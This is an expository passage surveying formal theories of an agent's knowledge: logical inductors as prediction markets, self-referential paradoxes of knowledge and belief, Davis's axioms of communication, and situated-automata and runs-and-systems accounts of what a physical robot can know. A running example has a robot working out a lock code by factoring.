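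The reasoner's probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 1/2. Programs called traders buy and sell these shares. A trader must compute its strategy for day n in polynomial time, that is, within a number of steps given by a fixed polynomial in n, such as 10n³. The strategy determines how many shares in each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's.

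A trader's shares on a given day are valued in every world compatible with the theorems proved so far. A "world" here is any assignment of true and false to sentences that treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Many of these worlds violate arithmetic, so they are impossible worlds, and the growing list of theorems gradually eliminates them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the market doesn't simply pay out when a proof appears because its prices would then measure whether a sentence is provable. When worlds are used to value shares, a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute can have a positive price, and its price and that of its negation can add up to 1.

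A trader exploits the market if the amount it could lose, in any remaining world on any day, has a fixed limit, but the amount it could gain has no limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked only $4.50 by then, and each share it buys afterwards makes a profit of 50 cents.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, these shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

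A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A trader exploits the market by making unlimited profits from a limited risk. The criterion is therefore weaker than the requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book, and the bookmaker's gain of 96 cents from the robot does not violate it.

### How the algorithm sets prices

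Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable logical inductors exist by constructing one:

1. *List the traders.* Pair every program with every polynomial, and stop the program when it has used the number of steps that the polynomial allows.
2. *Limit their losses.* For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy that scales down its trades so that it cannot lose more than b dollars in any remaining world.
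3. *Combine them.* Add up the trades of all the copies, giving the copy of the kth trader with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. Only the first n traders take part on day n. The combined trader can lose at most $2. If any single trader exploits the market, so does the combined one, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited.
4. *Set the prices.* Find prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world.

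Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of every sentence the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Since the trades depend continuously on the prices, the theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it gains nothing in any world. The algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one that is close enough. Without continuity there might be no such prices, for example if a trader bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more.

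The combined trader gains at most $1 in total over all days, so neither it nor any polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

### What follows from the criterion

The price of every sentence converges, because if it kept rising above and falling below some range, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent, so by Gaifman's result they determine a measure on complete theories. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1.

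The more interesting results are about prices before the proofs are found, since an agent that waited for each proof and then changed the price to 1 could also get every theorem right in the end. If a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in polynomial time, then the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever this price was too low, wait for the proof, collect the profit and start again.

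For example, suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but takes too long for anyone to run it on the nth input by day n. The price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1, even if there is no general proof that the program always outputs one of these numbers. The sum of the prices for the three separate outputs also approaches $1, though the individual prices need not be close to $0 or $1.

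If no trader can find a pattern in a sequence of sentences, the prices of those sentences approach the fraction that are true. Assuming that digits far enough along in π are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents and stays near it until the list of theorems determines whether the sentence is true.

These results have an odd consequence for a series of locks like the robot's. Suppose a fast program chooses two primes for each lock and displays their product. As n grows, the day-n price of the sentence that gives the correct code for lock n approaches $1, even if the products are too large for anyone to factor. This happens because a trader can run the program that chose the primes. If no fast program generates the codes, the result about sequences of theorems does not apply.

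### Estimating a real quantity

The same prices give an estimate of a quantity X between 0 and 1, such as the result of a long calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues define the estimate on day n as the average price of n threshold sentences:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)]

If the prices on day 4 are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the estimate is 2.4/4 = 0.6. If the reasoner is certain on day 100 that X is between 0.535 and 0.539, the first 54 sentences have price 1 and the others have price 0, so the estimate is 0.54. When the reasoner is certain about every threshold, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n.

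An average of prices always lies between 0 and 1, even when the prices are incoherent, as early prices can be. A perhaps more natural method divides the range into intervals, multiplies each interval's position by its price and adds the results, but this can give an estimate above 1, which is impossible for X. On day 4, for example, "X is in the third quarter" and "X is in the fourth quarter" might both cost 90 cents. Using the left-hand end of each quarter, the estimate would be at least 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.125.

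The estimates converge, and no sentence has to name the exact value of X. X need not be a mathematical quantity, since the basic sentences can describe the bits of a camera image as well as arithmetic. One could therefore introduce a name c for the robot's position and add its sensor readings to the list of theorems.

But the limiting prices would not always match a measure on the real numbers. Suppose the readings establish only that c is at least 0 and less than 1/256. The sentences "0 < c < 1/n" are consistent with everything on the list, and a program can write them all down. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices of any such sequence of sentences have a positive lower bound. So the market must always reserve some weight for a position above 0 but infinitely close to it, which no countably additive measure on the real numbers can do. This weight doesn't show up in the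 estimate, because in a world where c is infinitely close to 0, only the first threshold sentence is true, so the average is 1/n, which approaches 0 as n grows.

The same problem arises with whole numbers. Some programs never stop, although the axioms cannot prove this. For such a program, the probability of "it stops within n steps" approaches 0 for every fixed n, but the limiting probability of "it stops eventually" is positive, which violates Gaifman's condition.

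### What the prices cannot do for the robot

The step-logics described earlier let an agent's set of beliefs grow, but they give no probability to a sentence that the agent has not yet derived. A logical inductor does. The one that Garrabrant and colleagues construct gives only finitely many sentences a probability above 0 on any day, so a computer could store each day's probabilities as a list. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents logical induction as a theory of bounded reasoners who can assign reasonable probabilities to sentences before they can prove or disprove them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, offers it as one answer for agents that would otherwise treat a statement only as proved or not proved within a budget.

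The main weakness is that the guarantees concern long sequences of days and sentences. One can set every price on day 23 to 0, and the market will still satisfy the criterion. An early market may also price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, which would make the conditional probability of φ given ψ equal to 12 if the definition did not cap it at 1. The criterion does not determine what probability the robot should give "the code is 89" today.

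There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to stay close to 1. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any ε > 0, a day after which the price would stay above 1 − ε if the sentence were a theorem. One could then search for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller values of ε, whether the price ever fell to 1 − ε or below after the computed day. One of these searches would always succeed, because a sentence without a proof has a limiting price below 1. The program could therefore be used to decide which sentences are theorems, but no general method for doing this exists for Peano arithmetic.

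The algorithm is also extremely slow. Testing a list of prices can require checking every combination of truth values for the sentences involved, and 100 independent sentences have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues say they do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare them to ideal theories of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly but that have inspired useful methods.

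The robot needs a way to concentrate on a particular question and to decide which calculation is worth the effort, and even a fast logical inductor would have neither. Savage wanted a way to decide this for the bet on π. The robot at the door has one number to factor, and trial division, which is somewhere in the list of all possible traders, would factor it in 24 steps.

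## Paradoxes of knowledge about knowledge

A theory can attribute too much or too little knowledge to the robot and still be consistent. But when agents can also have knowledge about knowledge, the theory may contradict itself. The risk comes from self-referential sentences in the syntactic theory and from the large number of propositions in the possible-worlds theory.

### The knower paradox

If agents know sentences, it is natural to use a knowledge predicate and write Know(s) for "the agent knows the sentence named s". A predicate can express general statements that are hard to express with the operator K, such as "Kurt knows something no one else knows", an example from Banick's *Intensionality and Intentionality* (2017).

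A language with names for its own sentences can easily contain a sentence about itself. For example, the robot might store "The robot does not know the sentence at address 12" at address 12 of its memory. Basic arithmetic has the same effect without memory addresses:

1. Give every formula of the language a number.
2. For any number n, let d(n) be the number of the sentence we get by taking formula n and replacing its variable y with n. A program can calculate d, so the language of arithmetic can describe it.
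3. The formula "the agent does not know the sentence with number d(y)" has a number of its own. Call it m.
4. Replace y with m in this formula. The result is "the agent does not know the sentence with number d(m)". Call this sentence κ (the Greek letter kappa). By the definition of d, the number of κ is d(m).

So κ is true if and only if the agent does not know κ. Now add two principles:

- *Truth:* if the agent knows φ, then φ is true.
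- *Proof:* if we can prove φ from arithmetic and the principle of truth, then the agent knows φ.

Suppose the agent knows κ. Then κ is true, so the agent does not know κ, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore the agent does not know κ. This is equivalent to κ, so we have proved κ, and by the second principle the agent knows it. The two principles therefore contradict each other.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the paradox in 1960. It came out of their work on the surprise examination, in which a teacher announces an examination for the following week and adds that the students will not know the day in advance. Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, calls it a purified form of that puzzle. Kaplan and Montague assumed one instance of the principle of truth, that the agent knows this instance, and that the agent knows one particular consequence of it. The agent does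 not have to know everything provable. Montague's 1963 paper generalised the argument into a theorem about predicates of sentences. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) summarises the result as showing that treating necessity or idealized knowledge as a single such predicate leads to inconsistency.

The syntactic theory does not have to include both principles. If "knows" means "has in memory", κ is true as long as the robot has not stored it, and there is no contradiction. If the robot works through the proof and stores the conclusion, κ becomes false, so the robot's memory contains a false sentence. If "knows" means "can prove in Peano arithmetic", κ is the sentence that Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show that arithmetic is incomplete. Peano arithmetic avoids the contradiction because it cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The paradox is therefore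 harmless if any list of sentences can count as knowledge, but it is a problem for a theorist who wants an agent to be reliable, to know that it is reliable, and to learn from simple proofs.

Richmond Thomason obtained a similar result for belief in 1980, even though beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false. Suppose that an agent believes basic arithmetic and all the consequences of its beliefs, that whenever it believes φ, it believes that it does, and that for every φ it believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true". Let β be a sentence that is true if and only if the agent does not believe β. The agent can reason that if it believed β, then β would be true, and so it would not believe β. It concludes that it does not believe β. That conclusion is equivalent to β, so it believes β, and it also believes that it believes β. Its beliefs are therefore inconsistent, and since it believes all their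 consequences, it believes every sentence, including "0 = 1". The theory itself remains consistent, but the agent it describes is useless. The assumption to give up is probably that the agent believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true" for every φ. A robot that has found errors in its memory before has no good reason to assume in advance that whatever it believes is true.

### Why an operator escapes

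If knowledge is an operator K, one has to write out φ in full after it, so Kφ is always longer than φ and no sentence can contain itself. *Possible Worlds*, a set of lecture slides by the philosopher Volker Halbach, explains that one can therefore define truth at all worlds simultaneously, first for the simplest sentences, then for sentences that contain them, and so on. This method fails if knowledge is a predicate, because Know(s) is a short formula however complicated the sentence that s names, and s may name the sentence in which it occurs.

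Halpern and Pucella's syntactic structures avoid the paradox because they use the operator K, even though they define knowledge by a list of sentences. Conversely, the possible-worlds theory produces the paradox if it uses a predicate. Suppose that Know(φ) is true at a world if and only if φ is true at every accessible world, and that every world is accessible from itself, as knowledge requires. If the agent knew κ at some world, κ would be true there, so the agent would not know it there. The agent therefore does not know κ at any world. But then κ is true at every world, so the agent knows κ at every world, which is a contradiction. The paradox comes from combining a predicate with strong laws of knowledge, whichever theory those laws come from.

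Grim argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that representing knowledge with an operator instead of a predicate does not by itself prevent the paradox. The paradox could return in a language that also has the predicate "is true", because K(s is true) can replace Know(s), and s can again name a sentence that contains K(s is true).

### Repairing the predicate

Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1986 that one can keep the predicate by restricting its laws. Any sentence with the operator K can be translated into one with the predicate by replacing each Kφ with Know(s), where s is the standard name of the translation of φ. These translations never refer to themselves. If the principle of truth and the other laws apply only to translations, the predicate version is consistent whenever the operator version is. The paradox does not arise, because κ is not the translation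 of any sentence with K.

This repair lets a theorist write "John knows what Bill said", which Moore wanted to express but could not with an operator. If John knows what Bill said, and Bill said that it was raining, the laws apply and it follows that it was raining. But "John knows what Bill said" is not a translation of an operator sentence, so if Mary knows that John knows what Bill said, we cannot use the restricted laws to conclude that John knows it.

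Halbach, Leitgeb and Welch, in *Possible-Worlds Semantics for Modal Notions Conceived as Predicates*, looked for possible-worlds models in which a predicate can apply to every sentence. Halbach's slides list many patterns of accessibility for which no such model exists. These include every pattern where each world is accessible from itself, and also a pair of worlds that are accessible only from each other. κ causes no contradiction in the pair, since it can be true at one world and false at the other. The contradiction comes from a sentence that is true if and only if the agent does not know that it knows the sentence. Two steps of accessibility lead back to the starting world, so this sentence would be true there if and only if it was false there.

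A model exists for every assignment of truth values to the atomic sentences exactly when every path from world to accessible world ends. Suppose that no world is accessible from world 0, only world 0 is accessible from world 1, only world 1 is accessible from world 2, and so on. At world 0, the agent has ruled out every world and "knows" every sentence, so κ is false. It is then true at world 1, false at world 2, and so on. The predicate is consistent, but it cannot represent knowledge, because knowledge requires each world to be accessible from itself, which creates a path that never ends.

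Halbach and Welch, in *Necessities and necessary truths*, developed a different method, which Banick explains in detail. It replaces "φ is necessary", where "necessary" is a predicate, with "it is necessary that φ is true", which combines an operator with a truth predicate. The necessity predicate gets its meaning in stages, using a method Kripke invented for truth. At the first stage it applies to sentences such as "2 + 2 = 4", which are true at every accessible world and do not contain the predicate. At the next stage it applies to "'2 + 2 = 4' is necessary", and so on. The procedure settles more sentences at each stage and never reverses an earlier result, so eventually nothing changes. Sentences like κ never get a truth value. The drawback is that one cannot truly assert that κ lacks the property in question.

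This method also works for knowledge if an agent has to rule out every world where φ is false, as the possible-worlds theory requires. Banick shows that it fails for many of the weaker standards that philosophers have proposed. Suppose a medical student correctly diagnoses a common disease after only a visual examination. The examination rules out another common disease, but only laboratory tests can rule out a very rare one. The student knows the diagnosis according to a theory inspired by the American philosopher Fred Dretske, on which an agent knows φ if it has ruled out the most relevant worlds where φ is false, even if more remote ones remain.

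Making a sentence true at more worlds can destroy an agent's knowledge of it. Let w₁ be the actual world, w₂ the next most relevant world and w₃ the least relevant, and suppose that the agent has ruled out w₂ but not w₃. Let ψ be the sentence "the agent knows φ". If ψ is true only at w₁, the most relevant world where it is not true is w₂, which the agent has ruled out, so the agent knows ψ. If ψ becomes true at w₂ as well, the most relevant world where it is not true is w₃, which the agent has not ruled out, so the agent no longer knows ψ. A later stage might therefore reverse an earlier decision, and the proof that the procedure eventually stops changing its decisions no longer works. The same problem arises for theories that require a belief to be safe, meaning that the agent could not easily have held it falsely. Lewis's theory is an exception, because it only ignores some worlds as irrelevant,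 which amounts to choosing a different accessibility relation. Banick leaves open whether the other theories could get a suitable predicate in some other way.

### More propositions than worlds

Kaplan also found a paradox for the possible-worlds theory, even with an operator. It starts from an assumption that seems harmless, that any proposition could be the only one that a certain person is thinking at noon. Lindström, in *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar*, sets out the argument in steps, which are roughly these:

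1. Every set of possible worlds is a proposition.
2. For each proposition p, there is a world where p is the only proposition the person is thinking at noon.
3. Different propositions need different worlds, since two propositions cannot each be the only one at the same world.
4. So there are at least as many worlds as propositions.
5. But by Cantor's theorem, any set has more subsets than members, so there are more propositions than worlds.

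With four worlds, for example, there are 16 propositions, but at most four of them can be the person's only thought at some world. Adding worlds makes the gap larger. Lindström points out that the argument does not depend on treating equivalent propositions as identical, because finer distinctions would only increase the number of propositions.

The assumption is about thinking. *Higher-Order Free Logic and the Prior-Kaplan Paradox* (Bacon, Hawthorne and Uzquiano 2016) notes that a similar assumption about knowing is not even initially plausible. Nobody can know a false proposition, and on the possible-worlds theory, anyone who knows a proposition also knows all the weaker ones. But the same counting applies to information cells, the sets of worlds that an agent's knowledge leaves open. Suppose the only questions are whether a coin landed heads and whether Bob knows how it landed. There are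 then four worlds and 15 non-empty sets of worlds. If Bob's knowledge obeys S5, he has only three possible information cells: one world where he knows the coin landed heads, one where he knows it landed tails, and the two worlds where he doesn't know. None of the other 12 sets could be exactly what he has left open. So once worlds settle what an agent knows as well as how things are outside it, most sets of worlds cannot be the agent's total information.

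Lewis replied to Kaplan that only a tiny minority of sets of worlds can be the content of a thought. This is convincing for physical agents. A robot with a finite memory has finitely many internal states, so it cannot have a different thought for each of infinitely many propositions. Even if the robot had unlimited precision, the propositions about its position that it could verify would be the open sets, and there are no more open sets than positions, so Kaplan's counting argument would not apply to them.

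Kaplan accepted that his assumption might be false, but thought that logic alone should not refute it. Ding and Holliday, in *Another Problem in Possible World Semantics*, reply that the assumption conflicts less with possible worlds than with the way the argument quantifies over propositions. The assumption can be true if some infinite combinations of propositions are not themselves propositions. They then raise a separate problem for possible worlds that does not depend on quantifying over propositions.

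Adding impossible worlds does not help, and the philosopher Takashi Yagisawa noticed that it makes Lewis's reply harder to use. If no one could think a certain proposition, then in some impossible world somebody does think it, and thinks nothing else. If every set of possible and impossible worlds is a proposition, there is again a world for each proposition, and the counting argument applies as before. One could let a single impossible world serve for several propositions, each of which is the only one thought there. But if this contradiction occurs at all such worlds, "p is the only proposition thought" is true at exactly the same worlds as "p is and is not the only proposition thought", although impossible worlds were meant to distinguish such claims.

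### One proposition is enough

Lindström argues that Lewis's reply does not remove the difficulty, because Kaplan's assumption leads to a contradiction about a single proposition. Let λ be the proposition that everything the person is thinking at noon is false. By the assumption, there is a world where the person is thinking only λ at noon. In that world, λ is true if and only if it is false. Lewis could exclude sets of worlds that are too complicated to think about, but λ has a short description that anyone can understand.

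The logician Arthur Prior had proved a closely related theorem in 1961. Bacon and colleagues illustrate it with an example in which Kaplan writes on a whiteboard at midnight that everything he writes on a whiteboard at midnight is false. If this proposition were true, everything he wrote would be false, including the proposition itself. So it is false, which means that something he wrote is true. He therefore wrote at least two propositions, one true and one false, although the board has only one sentence on it. The proof uses only elementary logic and the rule that what is true of all propositions is true of each one.

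Prior's explanation was that Kaplan had failed to write any proposition. This is just about acceptable for writing on a whiteboard, but it is less convincing when the sentence is about what Kaplan *seems* to write, because one would have to deny that he even seems to write that everything he seems to write is false. Others have suggested that the sentence expresses several propositions, but they would need to explain what the additional ones are.

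Kaplan preferred to divide propositions into orders, as Bertrand Russell had done. A proposition about all propositions of order 0 has order 1, a proposition about all those of order 1 has order 2, and so on. No proposition can then be about itself, but nobody can generalise about all propositions at once either. "Everything the robot knows is true" therefore needs a separate version for each order, and it is hard to see how one could state the rule that every proposition has an order.

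Lindström's less drastic alternative is that "everything" covers only the propositions available in the speaker's context, and λ is not one of them. Lindström proves that if a collection of propositions satisfies Kaplan's assumption, its λ lies outside the collection. The assumption can therefore be true of every proposition available in a context. Bacon and colleagues consider giving up the rule that what is true of all propositions is true of each one. One could then say that Kaplan wrote that everything he writes is false, even though there is nothing that he wrote. They compare this to claiming that Alice said that Pegasus flies without accepting that there exists something she said flies. They explore this approach at length but concede that we may have to accept Prior's theorem, however strange it is.

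### Telling people things

Communication produces the same kind of trouble. In Davis's theory, where messages describe situations (worlds at a moment), each situation has a separate future for each thing an agent could do next. Four of his axioms are roughly as follows:

- Informing someone of something is an act of communication.
- If a speaker can communicate with a hearer, he can inform the hearer of any content he knows to be true when he starts speaking, and of no other.
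- When the message is complete, the hearer knows that the speaker has informed him of it.
- There is a content for every set of situations that the language can describe.

The axiom that for each content a speaker knows, there is a future in which he communicates only that content fails, although it seems natural, because new futures contain new situations. Davis includes the axiom in his paper but labels it "WRONG" so that readers skimming for axioms won't use it. Suppose there are three situations and the speaker knows which one he is in. Four sets of situations contain that one, so he has four true contents to choose from. If communicating each leads to a new situation, there are at least seven situations, and 64 sets now contain the original one. Communicating each of those 64 contents requires at least 64 new situations, which create still more contents, and so on without end.

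Davis admits that this argument is loose, and the fourth axiom covers only sets that the language can describe. His decisive argument needs just one such set. A message is obsolete if its content is no longer true when the speaker finishes, and a situation is misled if it comes at the end of an obsolete message. Suppose Ann tells Bob that it is raining, and the rain stops before she finishes. The resulting situation is misled. Ann knows this, so she can now tell Bob, "This situation is misled." If the situation at the end of her second message is misled, the content of that message is still true, so the message is not obsolete and the situation is not misled. If the situation is not misled, the content is no longer true, so the message is obsolete and the situation is misled.

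Davis's repair is a fifth axiom, under which communicating one content is the same act as communicating another if and only if the speaker and hearer have common knowledge that the two are equivalent. In Davis's 2004 example, Jack tells Jane that George Bush is at the White House. If they have common knowledge that Bush is the President and that the White House is at 1600 Pennsylvania Avenue, Jack has also told her that the President is at 1600 Pennsylvania Avenue. This is reasonable, because both messages leave them with the same common knowledge.

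The paradox depends on the assumption that Ann's second message has only one content, but under the new axiom it has many. When time advances in separate ticks, Davis's axioms imply that all agents always know the time. So if Ann speaks at tick 5, "it is raining" is equivalent, for her and Bob, to "it is raining and this is tick 5". By the time she finishes, the second content is false even if it is still raining. Every message therefore has a content that has become false, so the situation after every message is misled, and there is no contradiction. If we instead call a situation misled only when all the contents have become false, then no situation is misled, because every message also has a content like "it is raining or this is not tick 5", which is always true afterwards. Under either definition, "misled" no longer separates outdated messages from the rest, as it was meant to.

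The repair also stops the endless growth. Since everyone knows the time, two contents count as different messages at tick 5 only if they differ about some situation at tick 5. Speaking creates new situations only at later ticks, so these do not add to the messages available at tick 5. Davis can therefore build a model one tick at a time, which he uses to prove that the axioms are consistent and compatible with a wide range of physical theories. He warns that the misled paradox may return if the theory also describes the exact words a speaker uses, because a message presumably has only one wording. Such a theory would have to include quoted sentences, which would also expose it to the paradoxes of self-reference.

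### The unexpected hanging

Davis also tests his axioms on a version of the surprise examination. A judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged at noon on one of the next 30 days, and that he will not know that morning that it is the day. The prisoner reasons that it cannot be day 30, because he would know by that morning. He then rules out day 29 in the same way, since day 30 is already excluded, and so on back to day 1. He concludes that he will not be hanged. He is hanged on day 17, and he does not know that morning that it is the day.

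In Davis's theory, no possible-worlds model lets the prisoner know what the judge told him, as the prisoner's own reasoning proves. So the judge cannot inform him of it. This seems odd, since the judge's statement turned out to be true. Davis explains that messages in his theory can describe only what could happen from the moment the judge begins to speak, not what will happen. The formal version of the statement therefore means that the prisoner will be surprised *whatever the judge chooses to say*. This is false if the judge knows that the hanging is on day 17, because he could tell the prisoner the date. If he knows only that it will happen by some later day, he does not know that the statement is true, because he could tell the prisoner about that deadline, and for all he knows the prisoner will live until then and expect to hang that day.

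Davis does not regard this as a solution to the philosophical puzzle. He describes a judge who knows the date but can communicate only by playing one of two tapes. One contains only the statement that the prisoner will hang within 30 days, and the other contains the full announcement. Since the prisoner cannot know that the full announcement is true, the judge cannot inform him of it, which leaves only the message about the 30 days. But then the prisoner is certain to be surprised, and the judge knows this, so he should be able to play the other tape. The axioms are inconsistent with this arrangement, which Davis blames on the assumption that only two messages are possible. He concedes, however, that someone could build such a device, and that a richer theory of communication would have to deal with it.

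## What a physical agent can know and do

Engineers can describe what a machine knows by looking at its physical states, even if none of those states is a sentence. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted this approach, called situated automata, with the syntactic theory, which was then the usual one in artificial intelligence. In situated automata, knowledge is a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its surroundings over time. The engineer uses logic to analyse the machine, which need not use logic itself.

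### Knowledge as a correlation

*The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) describes a system as a set of locations, such as a computer's registers, each of which has a value at each moment. A world is a complete history of these values, and it is possible if it obeys the laws of nature. A location with the value v carries the information that φ if, in every possible world, φ is true whenever the location has that value.

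In one example, a location holds a switch and a number. If the switch is on and the number is 14, a man called Fred is at least 14 years old. If the switch is off, the location carries no information about him. When an engineer tells a compiler that 18-year-olds can vote, it produces a circuit that turns on a second switch when Fred can vote. The finished machine contains no sentence about Fred or voting. Infinitely many facts follow from a single value (that Fred is at least 13, at least 12½, and so on), but the machine needs no extra resources for them because it does not store them separately.

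*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi 1986) applies the same idea to systems with several parts, using an early version of the runs-and-systems model. A run is one way the system could develop over time. At each moment in a run, the system has a global state, which consists of the environment's state and a local state for each part. A part knows φ if φ is true in every global state in which that part has the same local state. Each part's local states therefore divide the global states into information cells, and the laws of S5 hold. Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external. A designer uses it to reason about the machine, which may be unable to answer questions about what it "knows".

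Suppose the robot's local state is just its 8-bit sensor reading. It then has 256 information cells, and it can always tell whether x lies in a given set only if that set is a union of cells. It can always tell whether x is below 1/2, because 1/2 is 128/256, a boundary between two cells. But it cannot always tell whether x is below 1/3, because a reading of 85 covers the positions from 85/256 to 86/256, which include positions on both sides of 1/3. Any lower reading puts x below 1/3, and any higher reading puts it above.

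The robot's action depends on its local state, so the action must be the same throughout a cell. If the robot should turn left when x is below 1/3 and right otherwise, any program will turn it the wrong way at some of the positions where the reading is 85.

Memory can help the robot learn more about its position. After a reading of 85, the robot could move 1/512 of a metre to the right and read the sensor again. If the second reading is 86, the robot started in the right half of the stretch, where x is above 1/3. If it is 85 again, the robot still does not know whether x is above 1/3. The robot has to remember the first reading and the move, and each further test adds to what it must remember. A robot with m bits of memory, including the sensor reading, has at most 2ᵐ local states, so it can have at most 2ᵐ information cells. Fagin and colleagues observe that an agent that never forgets generally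 needs unlimited memory, although finite memory is enough for a short interaction.

### States of knowledge that no machine can reach

The possible-worlds theory allows any pattern of knowledge that obeys S5, but some of these patterns may be unattainable in a given physical system. Fagin and colleagues give an example with two robots, Alice and Bob. Alice does not know whether it is raining in San Francisco, but she knows that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is not raining and Bob does not know that it isn't.

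Assume that the robots first observe the weather, then exchange only honest messages, and never forget anything. If it were not raining, neither robot would know that it was not. But Bob could then send the message "I don't know that it is raining", from which Alice could work out that it was not. The robots would have learned something about the weather just by talking, even though their combined observations did not establish it. That is impossible, so it must be raining. The same reasoning applies in every global state where Alice has this information, so she knows that it is raining, which contradicts the description.

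The argument fails if any of several assumptions is false. Suppose the fact in question is that the line between the robots is working, rather than that it is raining. If Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it, Bob knows that the line is working. Alice does not know whether it is, but she knows that if it is not, Bob cannot find out. This state was impossible under the original assumptions. It is also possible in the rain example if Bob never forgets that it is raining but may forget that it is not. What machines can know about one another therefore depends not only on S5 but also on their memory and how their messages travel.

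### Information in the wrong place

On both accounts, the robot at the door has the information that the code is 89 as soon as one of its registers contains 8,633, provided the reading is reliable and the lock always follows its rule. This is another case of logical omniscience. But Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition has an advantage because it applies to each location separately. *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Probable Epistemic Properties* even treats a machine's components as separate agents, starting from individual gates.

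Suppose a second register controls the keys the robot presses and holds 0 until the division routine finishes. Since 0 is compatible with every code, the second register carries no information about the code until the routine puts 89 into it. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, Parikh (2007) asks how we can learn anything from deduction if the conclusion is already implicit in the premises. Part of the answer, at least in a machine, is that deduction can move information to a place where it controls what the machine does.

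Rosenschein and Kaelbling describe this movement as a translation, which takes the meaning of a value in one location and finds the value that best represents it in another. Between finite locations, a circuit can always do this in a short, fixed time by treating every possible value separately, but it may need exponentially many gates. The number 8,633 has 14 binary digits, and a table of the smallest prime factor of every 14-digit binary number would have only 16,384 entries. For numbers with 2,048 binary digits, or about 600 decimal digits, the table would need more than 10⁶¹⁶ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

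Trial division is no better, because if the smaller prime has 300 decimal digits, there are more than 10²⁹⁰ primes below it to try. Much faster methods exist, but no published method would let an ordinary computer finish in a reasonable time. The robot could press the right keys, and a short program exists that would make it do so, but the robot has no feasible way to find that program. A large quantum computer could factor the number with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. What an agent can do with its information therefore depends on the kind of machine it is as well as on what it has observed. Algorithmic knowledge, which counts only what a given procedure can answer, gives the right result for both doors if we know the procedure and its time limit.

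### What makes a physical state store a sentence

The syntactic theory suits a physical machine in some ways, since a list of stored sentences can reflect the machine's finite memory and the time it takes to compute. But the theory needs an account of which physical state stores which sentence. Suppose that eight bits of the robot's memory are 01011001. These bits represent 89 as a binary number, 59 as two decimal digits of four bits each, and the letter Y in the standard code for text.

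The rest of the machine, not the bits themselves, determines which of these readings is correct. If the circuit that drives the keypad treats the bits as a binary number, the robot presses 8 and 9, and if it treats them as two decimal digits, the robot presses 5 and 9. It also matters which routine wrote the bits, and whether that routine writes 01011001 only when the code is 89. Rosenschein and Kaelbling similarly argue that symbols in a machine matter because they stand for conditions the designer understands, and because the machine's design ensures that those conditions hold. A syntactic theorist can accept all this and still describe the robot's knowledge with a list of sentences, but must then use correlation and behaviour to explain why one list is correct.

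The format of an agent's knowledge also affects what it can do. Moore's criterion does not distinguish "the smaller prime factor of 8,633" from "89". A syntactic theorist can require a numeral in the form that the keypad circuit uses, which correctly implies that the robot does not know what to type until it has finished dividing. This requirement depends on the lock, since a lock with its own factoring circuit could let the robot type 8,633 instead.

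### Knowledge as what guides action

Stalnaker defines believing P as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. For example, if the robot wants to reach the middle of the track, its belief that x is below 1/2 might consist partly in a disposition to roll right.

Behaviour alone does not determine what an agent believes, because its desires may also be unknown. A robot that types 83 may believe that the code is 83 and want to open the door, or it may know that the code is 89 and want to keep the door shut. Stalnaker adds a causal condition, that under normal circumstances an agent is in a belief state because of the facts the belief is about. This brings the account close to situated automata, and it has the same difficulty explaining the robot's behaviour at the door. While the robot divides 8,633 by one prime after another,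 no set of possible worlds explains this behaviour if it wants to open the door quickly. In every world where the display shows 8,633 and the lock follows the rule, typing 89 immediately would open the door sooner.

Another definition comes from agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how they can reason about a world that contains them. It concerns what an agent could do, whatever it actually does. A policy assigns an action to each environment the agent might be in, and P is the set of policies the agent could carry out. A fact is a question with a definite answer in each environment, such as whether x is below 1/2. Knowledge is then as follows:

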